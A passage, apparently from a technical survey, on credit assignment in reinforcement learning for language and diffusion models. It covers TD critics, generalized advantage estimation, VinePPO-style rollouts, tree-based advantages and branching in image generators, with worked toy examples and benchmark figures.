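Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson built an early and influential critic in *Neuronlike Adaptive Elements That Can Solve Difficult Learning Control Problems* (1983). Their program pushed a simulated cart left or right to balance a pole hinged on top of it. The only feedback was a penalty when the pole fell or the cart hit the end of its track, which could come long after the push that caused it. The program sorted all situations into 162 boxes. One part learned which way to push in each box, while the critic learned how strongly each box predicted failure. The critic could then penalize a push as soon as it led to a more dangerous box, instead of waiting for the pole to fall.

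The amount of praise or blame is the temporal-difference error. With $\hat V$ for the critic's estimate of the value function, it is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

Both $\hat V(s_t)$ and $r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1})$ estimate the reward from step $t$ onwards, but the second uses one more step of the trajectory. The temporal-difference error $\delta_t = r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$ is the advantage of step $t$ if the critic is exact. No reward follows a finished output, so its estimated value is zero and the error at the last step is $R - \hat V(s_{T-1})$.

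The same error can train the critic, by moving $\hat V(s_t)$ towards $r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1})$. This is called bootstrapping, because it fits one estimate to another. Monte Carlo training instead fits $\hat V(s_t)$ to the actual return. Actual returns are noisy but correct on average. Bootstrapped targets are less noisy, but they contain the critic's own errors and pass information back slowly. If the critic is a plain table, the first pass through a 50-step trajectory changes only the last entry, and the final reward takes 50 passes to reach the first.

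Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, applied the idea to text. Their actor translated sentences. For every word in the vocabulary, their critic estimated the score of the finished translation if that word came next. The score was a version of BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Since only training needs the critic, they let it read the reference. Its bootstrapped target was

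$$q_t = r_t + \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_{t+1})\,\hat Q'(s_{t+1}, a)$$

where $\hat Q'$ is a copy of the critic that changes slowly. When the copy kept pace with the critic, training did not work at all. They also rewarded each word with the change in the partial translation's score, a form of potential-based shaping.

The critic also sometimes gave very high values to words that the actor almost never chose, so it had little data on them. The update makes every highly valued word more likely, so these errors could make training diverge. Bahdanau and colleagues added a penalty that pulls all the predictions for a position towards their mean.

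Bahdanau and colleagues also compared two uses of the same critic. In the full actor-critic method, the critic's predictions replace the actual reward in the actor's update. The other version keeps the actual reward and subtracts the critic's prediction as a baseline. On 153,000 German–English sentence pairs, ordinary training reached a BLEU score of 19.3, the full method 21.7 and the baseline version 22.2. On more than 12 million English–French pairs, the full method scored 30.9 and the baseline version 29.8. They suspect that the baseline version's noisier updates helped on the small dataset by preventing overfitting. With a different network on that dataset, the two versions performed about equally well.

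### Generalized advantage estimation

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, made the choice between these two uses a matter of degree. If one adds up $m$ consecutive temporal-difference errors, the intermediate predictions cancel:

$$\hat A_t^{(m)} = \sum_{l=0}^{m-1}\delta_{t+l} = r_t + \dots + r_{t+m-1} + \hat V(s_{t+m}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

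This estimate of the advantage uses $m$ actual rewards and relies on the critic for the rest. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) averages the estimates for all $m$, with weights $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{m-1}$ for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The error $\delta_{t+l}$ appears in every estimate with $m > l$, and the weights of those estimates add up to $\lambda^l$, so the average is

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} \lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

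(This version omits the original formula's discount factor.) If the only reward is the final reward $R$, the sum can be rearranged as

$$\hat A_t = \lambda^{T-t-1} R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{m=1}^{T-t-1}\lambda^{m-1}\,\hat V(s_{t+m}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

The first two terms form a weighted average of the actual reward and the critic's later predictions. At $\lambda = 1$, this average is just the actual reward, and the critic serves only as a baseline. At $\lambda = 0$, the credit for every step except the last is the one-step change in predicted value, $\hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$.

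Lowering $\lambda$ reduces noise because fewer later steps influence the result, but it introduces bias if the critic is inaccurate. At $\lambda = 1$, the average update is correct however bad the critic is. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than noise, because more samples average out noise, whereas a biased method can settle on a poor solution even with unlimited data.

They tested the method on simulated robots and on a cart and pole with the physical constants from 1983. A two-legged robot learned to walk best with $\lambda$ between 0.96 and 0.99, while $\lambda = 0$ gave too much bias. They recommend updating the policy before the critic, because if the critic first fitted the latest batch perfectly, every temporal-difference error would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

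### Fifty choices with a critic

In the toy problem with 50 independent choices, the exact value of a state at the start of training is the number of good choices so far plus half the number of choices remaining. As before, $z_k$ is $+1/2$ for a good choice and $-1/2$ for a bad one.

Suppose first that the critic is exact and serves only as a baseline. Subtracting its value before choice $k$ removes the influence of all earlier choices, but not of the later ones:

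$$g_k = z_k\,(R - V) = \frac14 + z_k\sum_{j>k} z_j, \qquad \text{Var}(g_k) = \frac{50-k}{16}$$

For the first choice, the variance is 49/16, the same as under the shared reward. It falls to 25/16 at choice 25 and to zero at the last choice. Averaged over all choices, even a perfect baseline only halves the variance.

One-step value differences do much better. A good choice raises the exact value by 1/2 and a bad one lowers it by 1/2, so the temporal-difference error equals $z_k$. The update has no noise because it is $z_k^2 = 1/4$ in every run.

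Now suppose the critic overvalues the state after a bad choice by $d$. The one-step update is still 1/4 after a good choice. After a bad one it is $-\frac12(-\frac12 + d) = \frac14 - \frac d2$. Both are equally likely, so the average is

$$\mathbb{E}[g_k] = \frac14 - \frac d4$$

When $d$ exceeds 1, the critic ranks the state after a bad choice above the state after a good one. The average then becomes negative, and training makes the bad option more likely. With the critic as a baseline, the average stays at 1/4, and the error of $d$ only adds noise at choice $k+1$.

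For values of $\lambda$ in between, the result depends on how long the error lasts. If the critic misjudges only the state right after the bad choice, the next temporal-difference error takes back most of the undeserved credit, and the bias shrinks to $(1-\lambda)d/4$. If it misjudges every later state as well, the bias is $(1-\lambda^{50-k})d/4$. For the first choice:

| | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=0.95$ | $\lambda=0$ |
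|---|---|---|---|
| Variance with an exact critic | 49/16 | 9.2/16 | 0 |
| Average update if the critic overvalues only the next state | 0.25 | $0.25 - 0.0125d$ | $0.25 - 0.25d$ |
| Average update if it overvalues all later states | 0.25 | $0.25 - 0.23d$ | $0.25 - 0.25d$ |

A setting of 0.95 protects well against brief errors but barely against lasting ones. Lasting errors are plausible in text because a sentence that misleads the critic remains part of its input for all later predictions.

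A critic's predictions after each step can distinguish that step from its neighbours, but they can also reward it wrongly, and the policy can exploit these errors. Unlike a fixed scorer, a critic that keeps training on actual rewards can correct them. As the policy moves towards an overvalued state, it produces more examples of what follows from that state, and training on their rewards lowers the critic's estimate. This helps only if the estimate falls before the policy has moved too far.

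### DPOK, a critic for noisy images

Fan and colleagues' method for training image generators, DPOK, can use a critic as a baseline. They trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 to score well on ImageReward, which predicts how people would judge an image given its prompt. In most experiments, they trained a separate model for each of four prompts, such as "A dog on the moon", using 20,000 generated images per model. For comparison, they trained other models on a fixed set of 20,000 images from the original model, giving more weight to high-scoring ones. Reinforcement learning reached higher rewards, and eight human raters preferred its images for both quality and agreement with the prompt. For the prompt "Four roses", the original model drew whiskey because Four Roses is also a whiskey brand. After training, it drew flowers, and the reward rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

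Their critic $\hat V(x_t, z)$ reads the noisy image $x_t$ and the prompt $z$, and learns to predict the final reward by minimising the squared error. The update at each denoising step is

$$\big(r(x_0,z) - \hat V(x_t,z)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,z)$$

which corresponds to $\lambda = 1$, so the critic's errors cannot bias it. On "A dog on the moon", adding the critic raised the ImageReward score from 0.86 to 1.51, while a separate aesthetic score barely changed, from 5.57 to 5.60. Training on 183 prompts at once also reached a higher reward in less time with the critic.

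These gains are large, but they are measured against the basic DPOK update, which multiplies the gradient by the raw reward without subtracting any baseline, learned or not. Subtracting each prompt's average reward, as in DDPO, might have produced part of the gain without a second network.

DPOK also adds the KL penalty on individual denoising steps. The proof behind it takes two steps:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0)\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}(x_0)\big) \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{0:T})\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}(x_{0:T})\big) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\big)\Big]$$

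Here $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the original model, and every term also depends on the prompt. The inequality holds because ignoring the intermediate images can only make two models harder to tell apart. The equality holds because the probability of a path is a product over its steps. Both models add the same amount of noise, so each term on the right is the squared distance between their means divided by $2\sigma_t^2$.

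The exact gradient of this sum has a second part, which penalizes an early step for leading to noisy images where later steps depart from the original model. Fan and colleagues omit this part to save computation, so the penalty at each step covers only that step's own departure. This simplification worked well in practice. On the prompt "A green colored rabbit", training with the penalty achieved both a high reward and a high aesthetic score, while training without it could produce oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. When the model was trained on fixed images instead, the penalty improved the aesthetic score but generally lowered the reward.

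In a comparison by Black and colleagues, DDPO scored higher than DPOK on all four prompts without a KL penalty. The comparison does not isolate the effect of a critic, because the two methods differed in several other ways. DDPO trained one model for all four prompts, used different settings, including a learning rate 30 times higher, and normalised rewards separately for each prompt, which Black and colleagues liken to a value baseline. They took DPOK's scores from its paper, which reports them at only one point in training. Fan and colleagues list the critic as an addition for their runs with many prompts, which suggests that the single-prompt scores came from models trained without it. In that case, neither method used a learned critic in this comparison. DDPO also showed some exploitation of the reward, as the aesthetic score on "four wolves in the park" began to fall within 25,000 scored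 images.

### Critics as guides and critics for robots

A critic's gradient can also be used to train an image model directly. *VARD* (Dai, Zhuang et al., 2025) trains a network to predict the final reward from intermediate noisy images. It then backpropagates through this network to adjust the image model, with a KL penalty, so that its intermediate images have higher predicted rewards. This gives a training signal at every step, even for rewards that have no usable gradient, such as file size.

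The critic has a much harder task here than in DPOK. The image model follows the slope of the predicted value, so the critic has to predict correctly both how good an image is and which small changes would improve it. An error can push the model towards images that the critic overvalues, as in the toy problem with $\lambda = 0$. The KL penalty limits this by keeping the images similar to those on which the critic has data.

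Ren, Lidard and colleagues (2024) used a coarser critic in *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization*, a method for training robots. Their policy produces each robot action by denoising, so a trajectory consists of many actions, each with several denoising steps. The critic receives only the state of the robot and its surroundings, not the partly denoised action. All denoising steps of an action therefore share one advantage, apart from a fixed factor that gives noisier steps less weight. This means the critic assigns credit between actions, where the state is a strong predictor of later success, but not between the denoising steps of a single action. In their tests, this worked better than a critic that also received the noisy action.

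### Local and whole-trajectory objectives in GFlowNets

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) offer another test of step-by-step learning. A GFlowNet builds an object, such as a molecule, piece by piece. Its aim is to generate each object $x$ with a probability proportional to its reward $R(x)$, rather than to find the single best one. An early training objective, called detailed balance, compares neighbouring states:

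$$F(s)\,P_F(s' \mid s) = F(s')\,P_B(s \mid s')$$

$P_F$ is the probability of a building step, $P_B$ is the probability of the same step in reverse, and $F(s)$ is a learned quantity called the flow of state $s$. The flow of a finished object must equal its reward. Like a bootstrapped critic, this objective passes information about the reward back through a chain of learned estimates.

Malkin, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory Balance*, replaced it with a condition on the whole path from the empty starting state $s_0$ to the finished object $s_n = x$:

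$$Z\prod_{t=1}^{n} P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1}) = R(x)\prod_{t=1}^{n} P_B(s_{t-1}\mid s_t)$$

Here $Z$ is a single learned number, the total reward of all objects. Training minimises the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. The flows of intermediate states no longer appear, so the reward affects every step in the first update.

In experiments on grids, molecules, bit sequences and short proteins, trajectory balance generally learned faster than the local objectives and handled long sequences better. So an objective with a separate condition for each step can assign credit more slowly than one with a single condition for the whole trajectory, because the local conditions depend on quantities the model has not yet learned. This result does not apply directly to reward maximisation, but critics for long texts have a similar problem.

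### Why critics fail on long text

Most reinforcement learning for language models no longer uses critics. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found many methods that use actual returns and few that use bootstrapping. One reason is the extra memory and compute that a second large network needs. Another is that the standard recipe, PPO with a critic and $\lambda = 0.95$, can fail badly when answers are long.

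Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, studied this failure with a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME competition problems. Soon after training began, the model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The researchers identified two causes.

The first was the critic's starting point. Developers often initialise the critic from a reward model, a network that scores complete answers. Such a network has learned to give scores only at the end of a text, and it tends to score incomplete texts lower. Its predictions therefore rise as an answer grows, even if the answer is not improving. If they rise by $\epsilon$ per token, each temporal-difference error contains a spurious $\epsilon$, and GAE adds these up to nearly $20\epsilon$ for early tokens and less for tokens near the end. According to Yuan and colleagues, this bias towards early tokens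 made the answers shorter.

The second cause was the value of $\lambda$ in the critic's training targets. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, in the target for a token 100 tokens before the end. At 1,000 tokens before the end, the weight is about $5\times10^{-23}$, so early in a long answer the critic learns almost entirely from its own predictions.

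VC-PPO makes two changes to standard PPO. Before the main training, the critic learns to predict the actual rewards of answers from a fixed policy. During the main training, the critic uses $\lambda = 1$ while the policy keeps $\lambda = 0.95$. With a context limit of 8,000 tokens, standard PPO scored 5.6 per cent on AIME, GRPO 35.8 and VC-PPO 41.9. With 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8 per cent and GRPO 38.9, although GRPO was slightly ahead on a science benchmark.

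Another of their experiments varied only the policy's $\lambda$:

| Policy's $\lambda$ | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1.0 | 29.4% |

At $\lambda = 1$ the critic was only a baseline, and the score was below GRPO's. The gain came from using the critic's predictions for later states, which is evidence that finer credit can help once the critic is good enough. Schulman and colleagues showed that setting the policy's $\lambda$ below 1 adds bias when the critic is inaccurate. Yuan and colleagues mistakenly argue that it adds none, whichever critic supplies the predictions. Their derivation correctly drops the baseline $\hat V(s_t)$, but the critic's estimates of later states remain in the formula and cause the bias.

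A team at the same company, ByteDance, then extended the method. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, let the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the length $\ell$ of the answer:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,\ell}$$

This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. A token's credit then comes mostly from errors in roughly the next 5 per cent of the answer, however long the answer is. The final reward's direct weight at the first token is still only about two parts in a billion, so credit for early tokens depends on the critic.

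VAPO scored 60 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 50 for DAPO, which has no critic. Four of VAPO's seven changes to PPO do not concern the critic, so the gap does not measure the critic's effect. Removing one of those four, extra imitation of correct answers, lowered VAPO's score to 54. Removing the critic's preliminary training gave clearer evidence of how fragile critics are, because the score fell to 11, far below what the same base model reached without a critic.

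### Critics that reason before they predict

Better training may not be enough if the critic's design limits what it can predict. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained standard critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size, to predict the success of one fixed model. The larger critics were hardly more accurate, and results varied widely between runs. The paper on VinePPO, a method that estimates values by regenerating answers from intermediate points, separately measured critic error.

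Shan and colleagues offer an explanation from complexity theory. A standard critic maps the partial answer to a number in one pass through a fixed number of layers. If a widely believed conjecture holds, some value functions require more sequential computation than such a network can perform. Writing out intermediate reasoning removes this limit. However, the argument concerns worst cases, and it doesn't prove that ordinary half-finished maths solutions are among them.

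Their alternative, GenAC, is a language model that first reasons in words about the partial answer and then gives a whole number from 0 to 10 for the chance of success. It does this once per segment of the answer rather than at every token. The prompt includes the size of the model that wrote the answer and its recent success rate, because the value of a partial answer depends on who will finish it. The critic first imitates examples of such reasoning from GPT-5, and then learns by reinforcement. For a predicted chance $\hat v$ and an actual reward $r$, it receives

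$$1 - (r - \hat v)^2$$

GPT-5 was a poor critic, with a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. Its general reasoning ability did not make up for its lack of experience with the model whose rewards it was predicting.

The new critic was also better at comparing steps, which matters most for credit assignment. Given eight possible next segments, it picked the best one 33 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a standard critic and 12.5 per cent for random choice. In one example, it lowered its estimate from 0.6 to 0.1 when the model wrongly rejected a valid solution.

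On six mathematics benchmarks, a model trained with GenAC averaged 51.9 per cent, compared with 50.4 for VC-PPO and 50.2 for GRPO. The standard critic sped up early learning but gave almost no advantage by the end, while GenAC's lead grew during training. Each round of GenAC used about 2.1 times as much computation as a round of standard PPO. The methods were compared by training steps, so the results don't show that GenAC is the best use of a fixed computing budget.

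Shan and colleagues also argue that critics resist reward hacking better than process reward models, because a baseline leaves the training objective unchanged. This is true when the program subtracts the critic's prediction from the actual final reward, but not when the critic's later predictions replace part of that reward, as they did in the more successful settings of VC-PPO. The objective is still the final reward, but the updates can then favour steps that the critic overvalues.

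## Measuring a step's value by regenerating from it

A critic predicts how an unfinished output will turn out. With a generative model, one can also finish the output several times and look at the results. The training program returns to an intermediate state $s_t$, generates $K$ rollouts from it with the current policy, and averages their final rewards:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R^{(k)}$$

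The method generates $K$ rollouts from the state before a step and averages their final rewards, then does the same from the state after it. It subtracts the first average from the second to estimate the step's advantage. If 3 of 9 rollouts succeed before a line of algebra and 6 of 9 succeed after it, the line has an estimated advantage of 0.33. At the last step, the actual final reward replaces the second average. The method needs no second network, and its estimates are correct on average for any $K$. But they are only as good as the final reward, because the same reward scores every rollout.

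### SeqGAN

*SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) used rollouts to train small text generators. The reward came from a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish generated sequences from real ones. Because the discriminator could score only complete sequences, SeqGAN completed the sequence several times after each token and averaged the scores. This average is an action value, and SeqGAN used it as the token's credit without subtracting a baseline.

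The first test of SeqGAN used an artificial language of 10,000 sequences, each 20 tokens long, generated by a network with random weights. Trained generators were scored on how improbable their output was under that network, so lower scores were better. SeqGAN scored 8.74, ordinary imitation training 9.04, and a version that used rollouts but took its reward from BLEU, the overlap measure from machine translation, 8.95. Since both SeqGAN and the BLEU version used rollouts, SeqGAN's lead over it came from the discriminator. In a second test, 70 experts on Chinese poetry judged whether a human had written each of 60 poems. They accepted as human-written 60 per cent of the real poems, 54 per cent of SeqGAN's and 42 per cent of those from ordinary training.

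Training became unstable when the generator was updated many times for each discriminator update. The generator improved faster than the discriminator, whose scores then became misleading. Rollouts didn't protect against this because they passed the misleading scores on to every token.

### VinePPO

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to modern language models. It is named after the "vine" variant of an older reinforcement learning method, which also sampled several continuations from intermediate states. That variant saw little use because few simulators can return to an arbitrary state. Returning to a state is easy with text, because the program only has to feed the partial answer back to the model.

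VinePPO keeps the standard PPO procedure but replaces the critic with averages over nine rollouts. It splits each answer into reasoning steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation, and gives all tokens in a step the same advantage. It uses the rollouts only to estimate values and does not train the policy on them.

In one example, the model had to find the vertex of the parabola $y = -3x^2 - 30x - 81$. The two lines that completed the square received advantages of 0.2 and 0.5, and all the other lines received zero. In another answer, the line where the model confused $x$ with $f(x)$ received −0.6. In a third example, the model was adding 2 to a fraction, and two of its lines received −0.3 and +0.4 even though both were routine and correct. Noise can produce such pairs, because if the average at the state between two lines is too low by chance, the first line's credit falls and the second's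 rises by the same amount.

The experiments trained RhoMath (1.1 billion parameters) and DeepSeekMath (7 billion) on GSM8K and MATH. Every method used 64 answers per question, each at most 1,024 tokens long. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO and GRPO with both models on both datasets, and its lead was larger on MATH, the harder dataset. PPO solved 42.8 per cent of the MATH test problems with the 7-billion-parameter model. VinePPO was also more accurate at the same KL divergence from the original model. Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute this to the many steps that have zero advantage and so don't change the model.

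Each training step took longer with VinePPO, but it needed far fewer steps to match PPO's best accuracy on MATH:

| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per training step, PPO | 80 s | 312 s |
| Average time per training step, VinePPO | 380 s | 583 s |
| Reduction in steps needed | 9 times | 2.8 times |
| Reduction in total time | 3.0 times | 1.51 times |

For the smaller model, the average step times imply a speed-up of about 1.9 times rather than 3.0, so the size of the speed-up is less certain. These times compare VinePPO only with PPO. The accuracy comparison with GRPO gave both methods the same number of training answers but did not count VinePPO's rollouts, so it does not show which method performs better with the same amount of compute.

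### How accurate was PPO's critic?

To check the critic, Kazemnejad and colleagues generated 256 rollouts from each intermediate state and treated their average return as the state's true value. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of that average. For the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, the critic's accuracy started low and rose to about 65 per cent, while VinePPO's estimates were correct 70 to 90 per cent of the time. The critic sometimes gave high values to states from which the model almost always failed, and low values to states from which it almost always succeeded.

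They also sampled five possible next steps from the same state and checked whether each method could pick the best one. For most of training, the critic did little better than the 20 per cent expected by chance. Yet it did well on a standard measure of critic quality, with its predictions explaining 70 to 90 per cent of the variance in true values. A critic can score well on that measure by learning which problems are easy, even if it can't compare two ways of continuing the same solution.

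The critic's errors grew towards the end of an answer, while the rollouts' errors shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic had memorised typical openings but could not generalise to the more varied later steps. Rollouts become more accurate because the outcome is increasingly settled, so more of the continuations reach the same result.

VinePPO's gain over PPO comes from both more accurate value estimates and finer credit. PPO worked best with $\lambda = 1$, so its critic served only as a baseline for the actual reward. VinePPO instead credited each step using the change in value from one step to the next.

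### The cost of a reliable estimate

A single rollout with success probability $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)$. If two neighbouring states have similar success rates and each gets $K$ rollouts, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{K}}$$

| Success rate | Standard error with 9 rollouts per state | Rollouts per state for a standard error of 0.1 |
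|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.24 | 50 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 32 |
| 95% | 0.10 | 10 |

Suppose the success rate is near 50 per cent and a step truly raises it by 10 percentage points. With 9 rollouts from each of the states before and after the step, the standard error of the estimated difference is more than twice the effect. With 50 from each, the standard error equals the effect, and the estimate still has the wrong sign about one time in six. Reducing that to one time in forty takes 200 rollouts from each state.

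If an answer has ten equally long steps, rollouts can start from ten states, with an average of 55 per cent of the answer left to write. Nine rollouts per state therefore require as much text as about 50 complete answers, and 50 rollouts per state require as much as 275. Starting from fewer states is one way to reduce this amount. Zhang describes SPO, a method that splits the reasoning wherever it turns to a new subproblem and estimates one advantage per segment.

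Training can work even when individual estimates are unreliable, because their errors average out over many answers. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that VinePPO worked even with a single rollout per state, but it worked better with three and better still with nine. Using more rollouts also saved time overall.

In the toy problem with 50 independent choices, however, the same computation is better spent on more complete runs. With $K$ rollouts per state, the variance of the update for choice $k$ is

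$$\text{Var}(g_k) = \frac{101-2k}{16K}$$

For $K = 9$, this variance averages 0.35 over the 50 choices, compared with 49/16, or 3.06, for the shared reward. The rollouts reduce the variance almost ninefold, but they take as much compute as 230 complete runs. Using that compute to train on 230 additional runs with a shared reward would reduce it about 230-fold.

Real models offer better conditions for rollouts. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most reasoning steps hardly change the chance of success. Once an answer is certain to succeed or fail, all rollouts have the same outcome, so the remaining steps get zero credit instead of a share of the final reward. Rollouts also require only generating text, not the compute-intensive step of updating the network. Good training problems are also scarce, and the model learns little from more answers to a problem it already solves.

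Rollouts can also label data for training a process reward model, as in Math-Shepherd, which spreads their cost over many later uses.

### Reusing shared beginnings

Answers to the same question often begin with the same words, so a group of ordinary GRPO answers already contains some rollouts from shared states. Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, use these instead of generating more. Their method, TEMPO, arranges the answers in a tree that branches wherever two of them diverge. The value of a shared beginning is the average reward of all answers that contain it. Token $t$ of answer $i$ then receives

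$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R) + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

A token's advantage is its GRPO advantage plus the change in value at that token divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose three of six answers are correct, and four of the six begin with "Let", including all three correct ones. The value rises from 0.5 to 0.75 at this word, and the standard deviation is 0.5, so "Let" gains 0.5 in advantage. It receives 1.5 instead of GRPO's 1 in a correct answer, and −0.5 instead of −1 in the wrong answer that begins with it. Where the tree does not branch, the value stays the same, so the token receives the GRPO advantage.

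Tran and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics and medical questions, using six answers per question. With TEMPO, the larger model reached 91.0 per cent on MATH, compared with 87.6 for GRPO and 87.4 for PPO, and 79.2 per cent on the medical benchmark MedQA, compared with 76.1 for GRPO. TEMPO matched GRPO's best accuracy 1.4 times faster on MATH and 1.6 times faster on MedQA. The size of the gain is uncertain because the results for the smaller model on MATH differ between experiments. Its lead over GRPO was 4.6 points in the main results, but only 0.5 to 2 points in a separate experiment with groups of three to nine answers.

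TEMPO's added credit also depends on where the answers diverge. The value at the start of the tree is the group's average reward, and the value at the end of an answer is that answer's own reward. The changes in value along the answer therefore add up to $R_i - \text{mean}(R)$, and all of this goes to the tokens where the answer separates from others. Once an answer continues alone, its later tokens receive no correction. If the answers diverge in the first sentence and the decisive mistake comes a page later, TEMPO gives the mistake no more blame than GRPO does.

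Ordinary GRPO already makes some use of shared beginnings. When several answers start with the same tokens, those tokens receive an update from each answer, so their total update reflects the answers' average advantage. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves a general version of this equivalence and finds that answers overlap more as training progresses. TreePO, described in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), creates the overlap deliberately. It generates each shared beginning once, branches from it, and compares the answers within each subgroup at every level of the tree.

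### Branching in diffusion models

A program can also save a noisy image and denoise it several times. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Alignment*, used this in a method called B2-DiffuRL. Its backward progressive training starts with only the last few denoising steps, where the picture is already recognisable, and gradually extends to earlier steps. Its branch-based sampling generates several images from the same noisy image at the start of the interval being trained. The program keeps the best image if its normalised reward is positive and the worst if its normalised reward is negative, then updates the model on the images it keeps.

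The two images have the same early steps, so the difference in their rewards can only come from the steps in the interval. Those steps still share one reward per image, so credit becomes coarser as the interval grows. At the longest interval, the branches start from pure noise, and all the steps that generate an image share its reward.

Hu and colleagues compared B2-DiffuRL with DDPO on Stable Diffusion v1.4, using 20 denoising steps. The reward was CLIPScore, an automatic measure of how well an image matches its prompt. On new prompts about animals and activities, the original model scored 0.352, DDPO 0.370 and B2-DiffuRL 0.375. About 80 human raters also preferred B2-DiffuRL's images for how well they matched the prompts.

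Training with DDPO reduced the variety of the images and turned all the animals into cartoons. Cartoons tend to score better on prompts such as "a bear washing dishes", so comparing independent images reinforces the style along with the content. Two branches from the same noisy image usually share a style, so the difference in their rewards depends little on it. With B2-DiffuRL, the animal pictures kept their original styles, and a standard measure of diversity fell only from 1.318 to 1.313, whereas with DDPO it fell to 1.289. Separate tests of the method's two parts showed that branching helped to preserve the variety.

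*TempFlow-GRPO* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of a single denoising step. A flow model can generate an image without fresh noise, so the method adds noise only at that step and runs all the others deterministically. Each of four starting noises branches into six images at the chosen step. Images with the same starting noise differ only because of the noise added there, so the method can credit the whole difference in reward to that step. One continuation per branch is enough because the remaining steps add no randomness. The procedure repeats for the other steps. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) notes that this is closely related to the vine sampling that gave VinePPO its name, and describes a variant, BranchGRPO, in which the branches divide again.

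This procedure also shows how much each step matters. He and colleagues measured the spread of rewards for 200 prompts and found it largest when they added the noise in the first three steps. By the seventh to ninth steps, it was close to zero. The standard update nevertheless gives late steps more weight. With noise level $t$, step size $\Delta t$ and the usual noise schedule, the gradient for each step contains the factor

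$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta t\,(1-t)}{t}}$$

which grows as the image becomes cleaner. He and colleagues multiply the update by the amount of noise added, which is proportional to $\sqrt{\Delta t\,t/(1-t)}$. The product is proportional to $\Delta t$, so steps of equal size have equal weight.

On GenEval, which tests objects, numbers, colours and positions, TempFlow-GRPO reached 97 per cent after 3,800 training steps, compared with 88 per cent for Flow-GRPO. It reached 95 per cent in about 2,000 steps, while Flow-GRPO needed 5,600. The main cause was the new weights rather than branching. After 1,200 steps, the new weights alone had raised the score from 82 to 92 per cent, while branching contributed about 5 points and grouping by starting noise about 2.

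### When the outside world cannot be restored

Feeding the conversation back to the model doesn't undo an agent's actions outside the text, such as sending an email, altering a database or buying the last ticket. Zhang distinguishes three ways of returning to an earlier point: feeding the text back, resuming from the text generator's exact internal state, and restoring the environment from a saved copy. Even for pure text, the first two can give slightly different results, which adds noise to the credit assigned to single tokens. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to measure this noise.

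Zhang's first proposition gives conditions under which the average difference in reward between paired branches is an unbiased estimate of an action's credit relative to a reference action. Both branches must start from the same restored state, including anything hidden that affects the outcome, and both actions must be possible in that state. The branches must also use the same policy, time limit, scoring rule and treatment of randomness. An agent that negotiates with real customers cannot meet these conditions, but a coding agent in a virtual machine often can, because the developer can save and reload the whole machine.

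The second proposition shows that text records alone may not reveal even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a hidden condition is 0 or 1 with equal probability and leaves no trace in the text. The agent's action always matches it, and every run succeeds. Two different worlds, A and B, could produce these records:

| Hidden condition | Action taken | Observed reward | Reward for the other action in world A | Reward for the other action in world B |
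|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world A, choosing action 1 over action 0 gains one point under condition 1 and nothing under condition 0, an average of +1/2. In world B, it gains nothing under condition 1 and loses one point under condition 0, an average of −1/2. More records of the same kind can never distinguish the two worlds, so one would have to restore the situation and try the other action.

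The example works only because the action depends on something missing from the record. A language model chooses its action based on the text it has read, plus chance. If the record contains all of that text, hidden conditions can influence the choice only through it. Comparing many runs with the same history is then sound, provided both actions occur among them. The comparison can go wrong when the record is incomplete or the steps have different histories.

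### Comparing agents at the same state

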